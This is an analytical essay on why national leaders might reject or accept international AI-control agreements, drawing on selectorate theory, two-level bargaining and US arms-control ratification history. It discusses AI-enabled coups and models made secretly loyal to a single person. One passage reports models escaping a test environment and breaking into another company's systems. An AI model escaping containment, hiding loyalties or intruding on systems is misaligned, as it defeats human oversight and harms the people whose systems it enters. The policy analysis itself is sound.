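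A leader can give supporters private benefits, such as contracts and posts, or policies that benefit everybody. The same budget for private benefits gives each supporter a lot if there are few supporters, but little if there are many. Suppose a country of 1,000 people must choose between racing and an AI agreement. Racing yields 100 units of contracts and posts, which the leader can divide among the winning coalition. The agreement yields 2 units to every person.

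A leader with a coalition of 20 can give each member 5 units by racing. Each member would get only 2 units from the agreement, so the leader refuses, and the country gives up benefits worth 2,000 units so that the coalition can receive 100. If the coalition has 100 members, racing gives each of them only 1 unit, and the leader signs. The leader's choice changes at a coalition of 50, where both options give each member 2 units.

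Racing may also endanger the supporters themselves. If it imposed an expected loss of 1 unit on everyone, the coalition would switch to favouring the agreement at about 33 members. If the expected loss exceeded 3 units, even the coalition of 20 would favour it. Under this theory, then, rulers have a strong reason to refuse when their supporters expect contracts soon and see catastrophe as unlikely or distant, but much less reason when their supporters fear for themselves.

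It may also take little to change their minds. Each of the 20 supporters needs a little over 3 more units to prefer the agreement, or just over 60 in total, compared with the 2,000 units it would bring the country. Posts in a new inspection agency and contracts for safety research could supply some of what they need, though citizens might reasonably object to rewarding the people who stood in their way.

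Supporters of a leader with a small coalition and a large selectorate also have reason to stay loyal. If they back a challenger, the challenger may drop them after taking power, because many other people could replace them. This lets the leader pursue a policy that harms the country without losing the few supporters needed to stay in power. Critics have challenged the statistical evidence for the theory. Its proponents have conceded a flaw in some of their tests but still maintain that coalition size predicts whether governments provide public or private benefits.

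Under selectorate theory, democracies may sometimes prefer competition to agreement. Leaders with large coalitions are more likely to lose office after a defeat, so they choose wars they expect to win and put more resources into winning them. If the same held for AI, a democracy that believed it was ahead could compete very hard.

### Why a leader who is losing may carry on

A ruler can also refuse without expecting any special reward from victory, as the leader in the first example did. In the fuller calculation, an unbiased ruler refuses if signing brings a private loss greater than 0.184, the nation's gain from the agreement.

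Losing office could easily be that bad for a ruler. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) study leaders who know much more than their citizens about the merits of a foreign intervention. Because citizens cannot tell whether a decision to fight was sensible, they judge the leader by the outcome. The threat of dismissal discourages reckless wars, but citizens may also dismiss a leader who made the best choice available in a difficult case. The threat also gives a leader who is losing a reason to continue a war that well-informed citizens would have ended, because stopping would mean dismissal and continuing leaves some chance of recovery.

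A leader who had promised victory in an AI race could face the same choice. Suppose the country's chance of winning has fallen to 10 per cent, so that racing is worth only 0.336 to the nation. If the rival offers an agreement on unfavourable terms worth 0.6, the nation should accept. But suppose the public would see signing as an admission of defeat and remove the leader, while victory would keep the leader in office. Racing then gives the leader an 8 per cent chance of staying in office (a 10 per cent chance of winning in the 80 per cent of cases without a catastrophe), and signing gives none. A leader who cared only about office would keep racing.

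This gamble makes sense only if losing later is not much worse for the leader than stopping now. A politician who can retire comfortably after an unpopular treaty, but expects prison or death after a national defeat, has good reason to sign. The leader might also avoid the political damage of stopping by presenting the agreement as a success. That is easier before one side is visibly losing, which is one reason to negotiate early.

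### Why partial democracies may be the most aggressive

If fear of dismissal can make leaders take worse risks, dictators who cannot lose office may not be the most dangerous rulers. *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict* (Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström, 2011) develops this idea in a model of two countries whose leaders each choose to be aggressive or peaceful. Neither leader knows how much the other stands to lose by being aggressive. Most citizens want their leader to be peaceful towards a peaceful neighbour and aggressive towards an aggressive one. A minority of hawks always favours aggression, and a smaller minority of doves always favours peace. Citizens support their leader only if they approve of the leader's choice after seeing what the other country did.

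The regimes differ in how much support a leader needs to survive. A dictator needs none. The leader of a full democracy needs the typical citizen's support, and so must match the rival's behaviour to stay in office. The leader of a limited democracy can survive with the support of the hawks alone, but not the doves alone. That leader can attack a peaceful neighbour and keep power, but would lose it by staying peaceful towards an aggressive one.

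A leader gains μ by being aggressive towards a peaceful rival and loses a larger amount, d, by staying peaceful towards an aggressive one. R is the value of office and p is the chance that the rival will be aggressive. Each leader chooses aggression if the harm it would do them is below a cut-off. The table gives the formulas, with invented values of 2 for μ, 4 for d and 1 for R.

| Regime | Cut-off for aggression | If p is 25% | If p is 75% |
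|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | μ + p(d − μ) | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Limited democracy | μ + p(d − μ) + pR | 2.75 | 4.25 |
| Full democracy | μ + p(d − μ) + pR − (1 − p)R | 2.00 | 4.00 |

A higher cut-off means more leaders choose aggression. Limited democracies have the highest cut-off at both levels of threat. Full democracies have the lowest when the rival seems peaceful, but a higher one than dictatorships when it seems hostile. Fear on one side also raises fear on the other, because the rival knows that a leader who expects aggression is more likely to be aggressive.

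Baliga and colleagues tested the model on disputes between countries from 1816 to 2000, counting threats and shows of force as well as wars. They divided governments into three groups using a standard scale of democracy that runs from −10 to 10, on which limited democracies score between −3 and 3. This group includes Britain for much of the nineteenth century, when few people could vote, and Germany at the start of the First World War. In the main analysis, they compared each pair of countries with itself over time, which removes the effects of geography and other lasting differences between pairs.

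Pairs of limited democracies were the most likely to start a dispute, and pairs of full democracies the least likely. In one version of the analysis, two limited democracies had a 0.75 per cent chance of a new dispute in a given year. The chance was about 35 per cent lower for two dictatorships and 95 per cent lower for two full democracies. The sizes of these differences are uncertain, because about 30 per cent of the probabilities predicted by that version were negative, which is impossible. Another version avoided this problem but did not compare each pair of countries with itself over time. In that version, the chance was 59 per cent lower for two dictatorships and 74 per cent lower for two full democracies.

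The evidence that limited democracies were more aggressive than dictatorships is clearest before the Second World War. There were few limited democracies from 1946 to 2000, and the data for that period don't support the pattern with any confidence. The evidence is stronger if the analysis starts in 1985, but weaker if it starts in 1990.

A different result may matter more for the United States and China. Baliga and colleagues estimate that when a dictatorship becomes a full democracy, it is about 90 per cent less likely to come into conflict with another full democracy, but only about 12 per cent less likely to come into conflict with a dictatorship. American voters who wanted peace in general could still punish a president who seemed weak towards China.

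This research is better evidence that leaders' fear of losing office affects conflict than that rulers gain from conflict. In the model, office is worth the same to every leader, and none of them gets a special share of the gains from aggression. Jackson and Morelli's theory of political bias predicts that leaders of limited democracies will fight less often than dictators if they are less biased, but the historical evidence mostly suggests the opposite. An AI race also differs from a border dispute because voters can see troops at a border more easily than they can judge whether a rival is secretly training a dangerous model.

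### How AI could increase the prize for a ruler

Every ruler discussed so far, except the dictator in the model, has needed other people's support. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove much of that need. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, cyberattack and other skills useful for seizing power. Even dictators now depend on soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and these people can refuse orders. A head of state could replace them with AI systems and robots loyal to one person.

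Such a ruler could take power with far fewer accomplices. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces could not intervene, so an autonomous force would not have to replace the whole army. Strikes and civil disobedience might also fail, because AI could replace the people who stopped working. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the new ruler could then replace even the coup's supporters and might hold power indefinitely. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion AI workers, if each needed no more computation than a human brain. The range is so wide because estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of 10,000.

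In the selectorate example, AI would shrink the winning coalition. If machines replaced 15 of the 20 supporters, the remaining five could receive 20 units each from the race. A ruler who needed nobody could keep all 100. The country could then stay in the race even if very few people preferred it.

A ruler whose country is far behind its foreign rival, with little hope of winning the AI race, might also reject an agreement in order to use AI to dominate people at home. Whether the agreement threatened this plan would depend on its terms. A cap on future training might leave the ruler free to use existing models for surveillance and censorship, and take away only the larger prize of replacing the state's personnel with AI.

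Verification could be a greater threat. Aarne and Petrie describe one inspection scheme that includes random visits to data centres to look for unregistered chip clusters. To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to disclose what their models can do and how they are using their computing power, and to share powerful systems with several independent groups. Those disclosures would also help foreign governments check compliance. A ruler secretly preparing a loyal AI force would therefore have a private reason to resist inspectors, even if the country had nothing to lose from their visits.

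The argument holds only if AI becomes much more capable than it was when Davidson and colleagues wrote, and if governments and armies give it real control. They do not say how many leaders would seize power if they could. They think the most plausible plotters would start with more modest aims, and that some might believe they were preventing a catastrophe. The possibility of using AI to seize power gives rulers a motive to refuse an agreement, but nobody has shown that any ruler has refused one for this reason.

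### Why the same tools could threaten the ruler

A ruler who builds an AI army has to trust the people who make it. Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to attempt a coup are military officials, heads of state and the heads of leading AI projects. A company's chief executive could order its AI workers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which might eventually control weapons. Government testers might miss the loyalty, particularly if the company understood the technology much better than they did. Foreign agents could also plant a secret loyalty.

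A ruler might also take power with the help of an AI system and then lose power to it. Davidson and colleagues conclude that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support strong protections if they do not know who will control the technology.

This could change the decision in the running case. The ruler who values victory at 2.25 refuses the agreement. But suppose whoever controls the winning system might remove that ruler from power, which would make victory worth nothing to the ruler. If the chance of this is above about 16 per cent, racing is worse for the ruler than the agreement. A ruler who distrusts the generals and the technology companies might well think the chance is that high.

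But a sitting ruler may know who is likely to control the technology, and may expect to be that person. The ruler could also reduce the danger at home without negotiating with a foreign rival, by taking over the leading company, dividing military contracts among several suppliers or appointing trusted relatives to run the project. An international agreement would appeal to such a ruler only if these measures seemed inadequate, or if racing made them harder to carry out.

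## The case that rulers have their own reasons to sign

The biased ruler in the running case refuses to sign because winning the AI race would bring private gains. But a ruler already has power, wealth and protection, and would lose them all if AI escaped human control. Some of the best-known critics of the race think that rulers who understood this danger would cooperate to prevent it.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, usually makes the argument about countries. "People cooperate when interests are aligned," he said in Shanghai (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). He expects any country that learned how to prevent an AI takeover to tell the others, since no country wants one. He is much less hopeful about cooperation on other dangers. Shapiro's *Geoffrey Hinton* quotes him as saying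 that on autonomous weapons "countries will not collaborate".

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, applies the argument to leaders personally. Two of its senior figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online supplement, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* predicts that governments would join and help enforce a treaty "out of fear for their own lives".

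ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns in Britain and the United States for a ban on superintelligence, addresses the threat to rulers' power as well as to their survival. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour warn that "uncontrollable systems that can stage a coup" threaten the American government as well as humanity. They think a country would benefit from banning superintelligence even if no other country did. But data centres and existing AI systems have military and economic value, so Leahy and Alfour would have limits on those take effect only after enough countries had joined.

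Hinton shares their view of what leaders want, but expects a different form of cooperation. In a July 2025 interview for One Decision, *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, he compared the problem to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent nuclear war. But he doubted that a disarmament treaty could work for AI. The technology has too many good uses, he said, and countries would not give foreigners the server access that monitoring requires. He proposed that countries share research on making AI benevolent.

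Shared research would not require inspectors, but it could make an agreement to limit AI harder to reach. In the running example, the biased ruler signs if the risk of catastrophe is 35 per cent but refuses if it is 20 per cent. Research that reduced the risk from 35 to 20 per cent would therefore make the race safer, but it would also lead the ruler to refuse to sign.

### Why wanting to survive is not enough

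The argument depends on a claim about rulers' motives and a claim about their beliefs. Few people would dispute that rulers want to live, but this affects their decision only if they think the race might kill them and that the risk outweighs what they could win.

*If Anyone Builds It* concedes that a state might take the risk if its leaders believed there was a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. In the running case, even a government with no private motives would take that risk if it were certain to win, since 0.95 × 1.5 = 1.425, more than the 1 it gets from an agreement. The supplement answers that the real odds are far worse, because nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence, but it leaves open whether world leaders will come to agree.

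Its example of North Korea is only partly reassuring. North Korea broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has never used them against an enemy, which suggests that its rulers want to survive. But a country can build a nuclear weapon without setting it off, while in MIRI's view building a superintelligence would itself be fatal. The wish to survive would therefore deter North Korea's rulers from building one only if they understood that difference before they began.

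Donald Trump does not appear to share MIRI's beliefs. In September he said that "the AI will not be taking over the rest of the world" and called the idea a hoax, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. By November he was telling CBS that the risks were manageable and that he didn't "mind guardrails", as long as rules did not put the United States far behind China. He also offered to work on safeguards with the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections, so the change may have had more to do with politics than with a new view of the danger. Others in his administration take the risk more seriously. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* cites a Wall Street Journal account of a standing administration effort to monitor dangers including runaway AI systems.

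Xi Jinping has warned publicly about losing control of AI, although DigiChina's *Forum* finds it unclear whether China's leaders mean the same danger as researchers who fear an AI takeover. A leader can believe in that danger and still fear a rival more. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, says American leaders do think AI is risky, but when they think about China they worry most about technological competition.

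### What might change rulers' minds

Hinton has tried to persuade leaders directly. In November 2026 he was scheduled to brief the 27 EU heads of state and government in Dublin, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). He planned to tell them that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Most of the leaders had come to discuss how Europe could catch up with the United States and China, so he would be warning them about a race they wanted to join.

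He puts more hope in a disaster. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026), a Hungarian report of his interview with the Guardian, says he expects an AI "Chernobyl" this year or next, such as a worldwide blackout or an attack that stops the global payment system for a week. He thinks it would bring every world leader except Trump to their senses. It might, but a leader could also respond to such an attack by demanding more powerful AI for defence. A smaller incident has already failed to convince Trump, who was still calling the danger a hoax in September, after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

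Rulers' beliefs also depend on whom they listen to. Trump made his "hoax" remark in a phone call to Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia while Huang was on stage at a conference. Hinton says in NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* that Huang has a large financial interest in continued progress because he sells the chips. The investor Michael Burry suggests that AI companies, in turn, may talk up the danger to raise their valuations before selling shares to the public. A ruler who would rather keep racing can easily find an expert to say that the danger is small.

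Hinton's opinion of technology executives weakens the claim that understanding leads to restraint. He told the Guardian he believed that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understood the risks but cared only about money. Musk and Altman have both publicly called for slower development, and a company that stopped alone would lose its profits without ending the danger, because its competitors would continue. Even so, if Hinton is right about them, some powerful people can know that a technology might kill them and still build it, and rulers might do the same.

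MIRI's argument does not depend on convincing every ruler. If the leaders of the United States, China, Russia and a few other powers believed that their own survival depended on stopping superintelligence, they could threaten any country that tried to build it. The supplement includes military force among these threats and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Such threats could deter a smaller state whose leader did not believe in the danger. They would be much less effective against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and most of the world's AI computing power, so the beliefs of those two countries' leaders matter most.

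### How much danger it takes to persuade a biased ruler

The running case shows how fear of catastrophe and fear of defeat combine. Call the value of racing without a catastrophe V, and the risk of catastrophe r. Racing is then worth (1 − r) × V, and signing, which is worth 1, is the better choice when

r > 1 − 1/V.

The table applies this to the nation and to three rulers. In every row the country has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so V is 0.6 times the value of victory plus 0.4 times the value of defeat.

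| Decision-maker | Victory | Defeat | V | Signs if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 | about 2% |
| Ruler who values victory 1.5 times as much | 2.25 | 0.3 | 1.35 + 0.12 = 1.47 | about 32% |
| The same ruler, if defeat is worth nothing | 2.25 | 0 | 1.35 | about 26% |
| Ruler with no extra gain from victory, if defeat is worth nothing | 1.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0% (signs at any risk) |

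The argument is strongest in the last row, where a ruler who gains nothing extra from victory but would lose everything in a defeat is more willing to sign than the nation. The two rows above it show how a private prize for winning can outweigh the fear of defeat. The prospect of losing everything lowers the biased ruler's threshold by only about 6 percentage points, because that ruler expects to win. At the 20 per cent risk assumed so far, the biased ruler refuses to sign either way.

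Fear of defeat has a greater effect on the weaker side. If the rival's ruler, who has a 40 per cent chance of winning, also values victory at 2.25 and defeat at 0.3, that ruler signs once the risk exceeds about 7 per cent. If defeat is worth nothing, racing is worth at most 0.9, so the rival's ruler signs however low the risk is. But an agreement needs both signatures, and the ruler who is ahead in the race is the one who holds out.

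Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. A biased ruler in the table could accept that estimate, want very much to survive, and still refuse to sign. The comparison is rough, because Hinton's figure covers the next thirty years and is not specifically about an unrestrained race. MIRI considers the race close to certain death, and a ruler who agreed would sign in every row of the table. For a biased ruler, whether the danger is closer to Hinton's estimate or MIRI's matters more than whether defeat means ruin.

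This calculation is hypothetical. The percentages in the last column refer to the ruler's estimate of the risk, which may be far from the true risk. The multiple of 1.5 is invented, and it may be too high for a secure, comfortable ruler with little more to gain. If defeat is worth nothing and the risk is 20 per cent, the ruler signs as long as the multiple is below about 1.39. The calculation does show that a ruler's desire to live is not enough to align the ruler's decision with the nation's interest.

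### How limits on AI could protect a regime

Rulers may also want limits on AI because it could help people in their own country remove them from power. Leahy and Alfour quote an AI company's chief executive warning that companies like his could use AI to seize power from governments. Generals might also seize power, through the kind of AI-enabled coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. Authoritarian governments also worry about the public. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that China's government fears chatbots could lead people to question the Communist Party, and that it formalised rules for training chatbots in November 2025.

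Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, says in Newsio (2024) that China's government would have a reason not to build AGI "even if the U.S. didn't exist," because the government wants to stay in control.

But a government can deal with many of these threats by itself, so they give rulers a reason to sign an international agreement mainly when acting alone has serious drawbacks. A ruler who restrains the country's AI companies may fall behind a foreign rival that does not restrain its own. If the rival accepts the same limits, the ruler can weaken the companies without falling behind. An agreement could also stop foreign developers from releasing systems that the ruler's opponents might use.

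This motive could be enough to change the biased ruler's decision. Earlier, changing it took a 16 per cent chance that whoever controlled the winning system would remove the ruler. If defeat is also worth nothing to the ruler, a chance of about 7 per cent is enough.

Insecure rulers may equally decide to keep inspectors out, as Saddam Hussein did, or want the most powerful AI for themselves. Regime security gives them a reason to limit other people's AI, but they would probably want an agreement that exempted their own security services.

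### Agreements that suit rulers better than their peoples

Suppose the biased ruler negotiates a version of the agreement that lets the government monitor all private computing and protects a friendly company from competition. The ruler signs because this version is worth 1.3 to him or her, compared with 1.176 for racing. For the nation, it is worth only 0.7, compared with 0.816 for racing. The agreement might reduce the risk of catastrophe as promised and still leave citizens worse off.

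Terms that favour the ruler can still benefit the public. The ruler needs a little over 0.176 extra to sign the ordinary agreement, and the nation gains 0.184 from that agreement. If the public lost no more than the ruler gained from the extra benefit, both would end up slightly better off than in a race. If the public lost more than 0.184, it would be worse off than with no agreement.

Rulers could also divide control of AI between themselves at other countries' expense. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Washington and Beijing could agree to keep their own advanced systems and forbid everyone else from building any. People elsewhere might be safer from catastrophe, but they would depend on two governments they had not chosen.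 According to Wang, China's government already suspects Washington of something similar, and sees calls to slow development as an American attempt to secure technological dominance.

The details of enforcement could create this kind of power. In one chip design that Aarne and Petrie study, chips would stop working normally unless a group of governments regularly renewed their permission. If the group had three governments and renewal needed a majority, any two could refuse to renew until the third met their demands. Giving each government a veto over rule changes would protect the third, but it would also make necessary changes harder.

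Companies could benefit in a similar way. If an agreement capped training at the level of today's best models, no new company could build a better one, and the firms that already had such models would keep their lead. Large firms can also pay for audits and licences more easily than small ones. The leading firms may not want this, though. Hinton told NDTV that companies say they favour regulation but oppose nearly any specific proposal. They may expect regulation to hurt them more than it protects them, or they may be waiting for rules that suit them.

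Surveillance is harder to separate from a legitimate agreement, because inspectors looking for secret training runs need to know who is using large numbers of chips and roughly what for. A government could use the same records to find its critics. Official promises to keep AI "under human control" leave open which humans will control it. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF, 2026) reports that Chinese rules require AI to uphold "core socialist values" and that critics of AI surveillance have faced censorship and reprisals.

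### What could keep such an agreement honest

Publishing the agreement would let citizens see which companies and agencies it exempted. Governments may need to keep some inspection methods secret, but they have much less reason to hide the rules. Neither side has published the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen, so citizens cannot check it for exemptions.

Technical limits could protect citizens even from a government that ignored its promises. Aarne and Petrie suggest a fallback set of rules, which they compare to a bill of rights, that would always allow small computations. This would prevent any group of governments from using the chips to censor small AI models everywhere. They warn that the rules would be very difficult to build into early versions.

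Wide membership would make it harder for two powers to write the rules for themselves. The Korea Times calls for countries with little computing power to pool their resources so that they have a say in the standards, and Xi has promoted a broader organisation of his own. In July he criticised countries for placing their own security above that of others, according to Fortune (2026). But the members of such bodies are governments, which can defend their countries against Washington and Beijing and may still agree with one another on terms that help them all monitor their citizens.

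A legislature that has to approve the agreement can demand that a leader remove such terms. This works only if the legislature is independent and its members can hear from critics, so it offers much less protection in China than in the United States. The approval requirement also gives companies and others who would lose from a good agreement a chance to block it.

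## The case that willing leaders are blocked at home

A leader can want an agreement and still fail to get one. Suppose the leader in the running case has no private stake in the race, so signing is worth 1 and racing is worth 0.816, the same as for the nation. The agreement also needs the vote of a senator whose largest donors would lose money under it. If the senator puts that private loss at 0.3, signing is worth only 0.7 to the senator, which is less than racing, so the senator votes no. A benefit that the senator valued at a little over 0.116 would change the vote, and the country would still be better off than if it raced, as long as providing the benefit reduced the national payoff by less than 0.184.

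The agreement may never reach a vote. Suppose the leader would lose authority worth 0.1 in a public defeat. The leader then gains 0.184 if the senator agrees and loses 0.1 otherwise, so will try only if the chance of success is above about 35 per cent. If the loss would be 0.3, the chance has to be above about 62 per cent. Anyone who counts only the treaties that legislatures rejected will therefore underestimate how often domestic opposition prevents agreements.

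### Bargaining at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiations as a two-level game. The leader bargains with a foreign government at one table and with domestic ratifiers at another. Ratifiers are the people and bodies whose consent an agreement needs, by law or in practice. They are often legislators, but a trade union is also a ratifier if it can wreck an economic programme by refusing to cooperate. Japan's armed forces were ratifiers when the country joined the London Naval Treaty in 1930.

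A country's win-set is every version of an agreement that its ratifiers would approve. The two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Ratifiers can only accept or reject what the leader brings home, because any change would reopen the talks with the foreign government. They therefore compare the agreement with having no agreement, even if they can imagine a better deal. Few versions will satisfy ratifiers who expect to do well without one, such as a senator who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and expects the United States to win the race.

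Suppose the strictness of an AI agreement runs from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete ban on advanced AI). The foreign government needs at least 4, and the leader accepts anything from 2 to 8, so they could settle anywhere from 4 to 8. But the pivotal ratifier, whose vote decides whether the agreement is ratified, accepts at most 3, so no deal is possible. If the leader offers a side payment, such as a research centre in the ratifier's home state, and the ratifier then accepts anything up to 5, the two governments can settle anywhere from 4 to 5.

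Putnam argues that negotiators should judge a side payment by how much it improves the chance of ratification, not by its total value to the country. A tariff cut that helps farmers in one undecided senator's state may do more to secure ratification than a larger concession spread across the whole economy. The foreign government can offer such a concession, since it also wants the agreement ratified.

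### Why a narrow win-set can help a negotiator

A ratifier's reluctance can get the leader better terms, but too much of it prevents a deal. Suppose the foreign government wants stricter limits than the leader does. On a scale where higher numbers are stricter, the foreign government accepts nothing below 4 and the leader accepts nothing above 8. Assume also that they always settle halfway between the loosest and strictest versions that everyone would accept. If the leader needs nobody's approval, they settle at 6. If a ratifier must approve the deal and accepts at most 5, they settle at 4.5, which the leader prefers. If the ratifier accepts at most 3, there is no deal.

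The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out this advantage in 1960. American negotiators used it in the 1970s, when they repeatedly warned Panama that a canal treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. Putnam notes that diplomats from a secure dictatorship cannot make such a claim as convincingly.

Leaders also have a reason to exaggerate their domestic constraints, because foreign governments usually know little about each other's internal politics. A leader whose ratifier would accept 5 might claim the limit is 4.1. The foreign government might give way, or it might decide that such a weak agreement is not worth the trouble.

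A foreign government must also consider whether the leader can keep a promise. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a leader intends to comply but cannot win approval at home. Inspections do not prevent this. A government that doubts its partner can keep its promise will want more in return for signing, which makes the agreement harder to get approved in the partner's country.

It can be difficult to tell whether a leader was blocked or unwilling. The US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, apparently blocking President Woodrow Wilson. But Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80 per cent of the Senate and the public favoured the treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France would have accepted. Wilson refused them, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." A leader can veto a deal even if every ratifier is willing.

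Foreign pressure sometimes helps a leader overcome opponents at home. At the 1978 Bonn summit, the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to an economic stimulus that he appeared to resist but privately favoured. He probably could not have got it past his finance ministry and the central bank without the foreign demands and the concessions that came with them. An American president who wanted to restrain AI companies might use a Chinese offer in the same way. But Putnam expects pressure from an adversary to provoke a backlash more often than pressure from an ally, so a public demand from Beijing could make legislators less willing to agree.

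### How elections and divided government change the bargain

Schelling's advantage depends on the leader knowing roughly what the ratifiers will accept. In *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, Milner and Rosendorff (1997) examined what happens when an election makes the ratifiers' position uncertain. In their model without elections, trade agreements become more protectionist as the preferences of the executive and the legislature diverge. The executive can use the legislature's resistance to win foreign concessions, but only if the legislature is not too hawkish.

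When the model includes an election and the executive can no longer predict the legislature's preferences exactly, greater division makes ratification more likely to fail, makes the agreement more protectionist, and weakens the executive's influence over the foreign government.

Suppose an election falls between the signing of an AI agreement and the vote to ratify it. On the strictness scale, the pivotal ratifier now accepts up to 5, but may lose to someone who accepts only up to 4.2. If the governments agree on 4.5, the election could prevent ratification. An agreement at 4.1 could be ratified whoever wins, but it would be weaker than one the current ratifier would have approved.

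A successor can also reopen an agreement already in force. *Re-election and Renegotiation* models a negotiation in which voters may replace one of the leaders and the existing deal becomes the starting point for new talks. It cites the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal as examples. The threat of replacement can help the negotiations or cause them to fail. For instance, a foreign government might offer generous terms to a leader it prefers to the likely successor, or it might wait for the successor.

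Voters can constrain a leader even when no legislature votes on the agreement. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) points out that formal ratification is rare, and models leaders who choose agreements with re-election in mind. Voters constrain leaders in this way only if they care about the subject, and they have seldom cared much about the details of arms control.

### Three ways for the United States to make an agreement

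In the United States, the legal form of an agreement determines who has to approve it. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can block one. Congress can instead approve an agreement by passing a law, which takes a majority in both houses, although opponents in the Senate can usually hold up the bill until 60 senators vote to end debate. A president can also make an executive agreement alone if the Constitution or an existing law provides the authority.

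Congress has restricted the use of executive agreements on arms control. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, as later amended, bars the government from committing the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or under a law passed by Congress. President Richard Nixon therefore sent both houses the Interim Agreement of 1972, the part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) that limited offensive missiles.

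It is unclear how much of an AI agreement the 1961 law would cover. A binding rule that humans must approve military strikes might count as a limit on armaments. A cap on training by private companies might not, but the president would still need legal power to enforce it, which Congress would probably have to grant. The law does not prevent political promises without legal force. The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen may be one.

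Leaving an agreement takes much less support than joining one. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, both without a Senate vote. The Supreme Court has never settled whether a president needs the Senate's approval to withdraw. An executive agreement or a political promise is even easier to abandon. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, less than three years after Barack Obama's government negotiated it.

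Laws passed to carry out an agreement last longer, because they remain in force until Congress repeals them. If Congress had required licences and inspections for AI developers by law, American companies would still have to comply after a president withdrew from the agreement. A foreign government worried about the next president should therefore care more about whether the agreement's limits are in American law and have support in both parties than about whether it is called a treaty.

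### What the Senate approved, and what the sceptics received

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) lists 15 major arms control agreements that both the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia signed between 1963 and 2010. The Senate eventually approved 13 of them, though it did not approve two limits on nuclear tests from the 1970s until 1990. It rejected one agreement, and President Jimmy Carter withdrew the other. The success rate is high partly because presidents avoided agreements they expected the Senate to reject.

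The table gives the votes on seven of these agreements and the main concessions to sceptics. The percentages refer to Republican senators who voted.

| Agreement and year of Senate action | President who signed it | Senate vote | Republicans in favour | What sceptics received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Kennedy (Democrat) | 80–19 | 76% | More underground tests and continued support for weapons laboratories |
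| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 | 100% | New submarine and bomber programmes |
| SALT II, withdrawn 1980 | Carter (Democrat) | None | – | A defence budget increase of about 4% |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 | 91% | A condition against later reinterpretation of the treaty |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | Clinton (Democrat) | 48–51 | 7% | A programme to maintain warheads without testing them |
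| Moscow Treaty (SORT), 2003 | George W. Bush (Republican) | 95–0 | 100% | Very little |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 | 32% | About $85 billion for nuclear modernisation |

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. To win over the heads of the armed services (the Joint Chiefs of Staff), John F. Kennedy promised to keep testing underground, maintain the weapons laboratories and stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. These promises reassured senators, but they meant that the nuclear competition continued underground.

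In 1988 senators asked Ronald Reagan for much less. Their most important condition protected the Senate's authority by requiring later presidents to get approval from the Senate or Congress before reinterpreting the treaty.

Bill Clinton promised to pay for research that would keep American warheads reliable after all nuclear tests had ended. Republicans defeated the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999, which according to Bower (2008) is widely considered the worst foreign-policy defeat of Clinton's presidency. The treaty failed despite the large offer of funding, so leaders cannot assume they can always buy enough support at home to pass an agreement.

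### Why senators trust hawks more than doves

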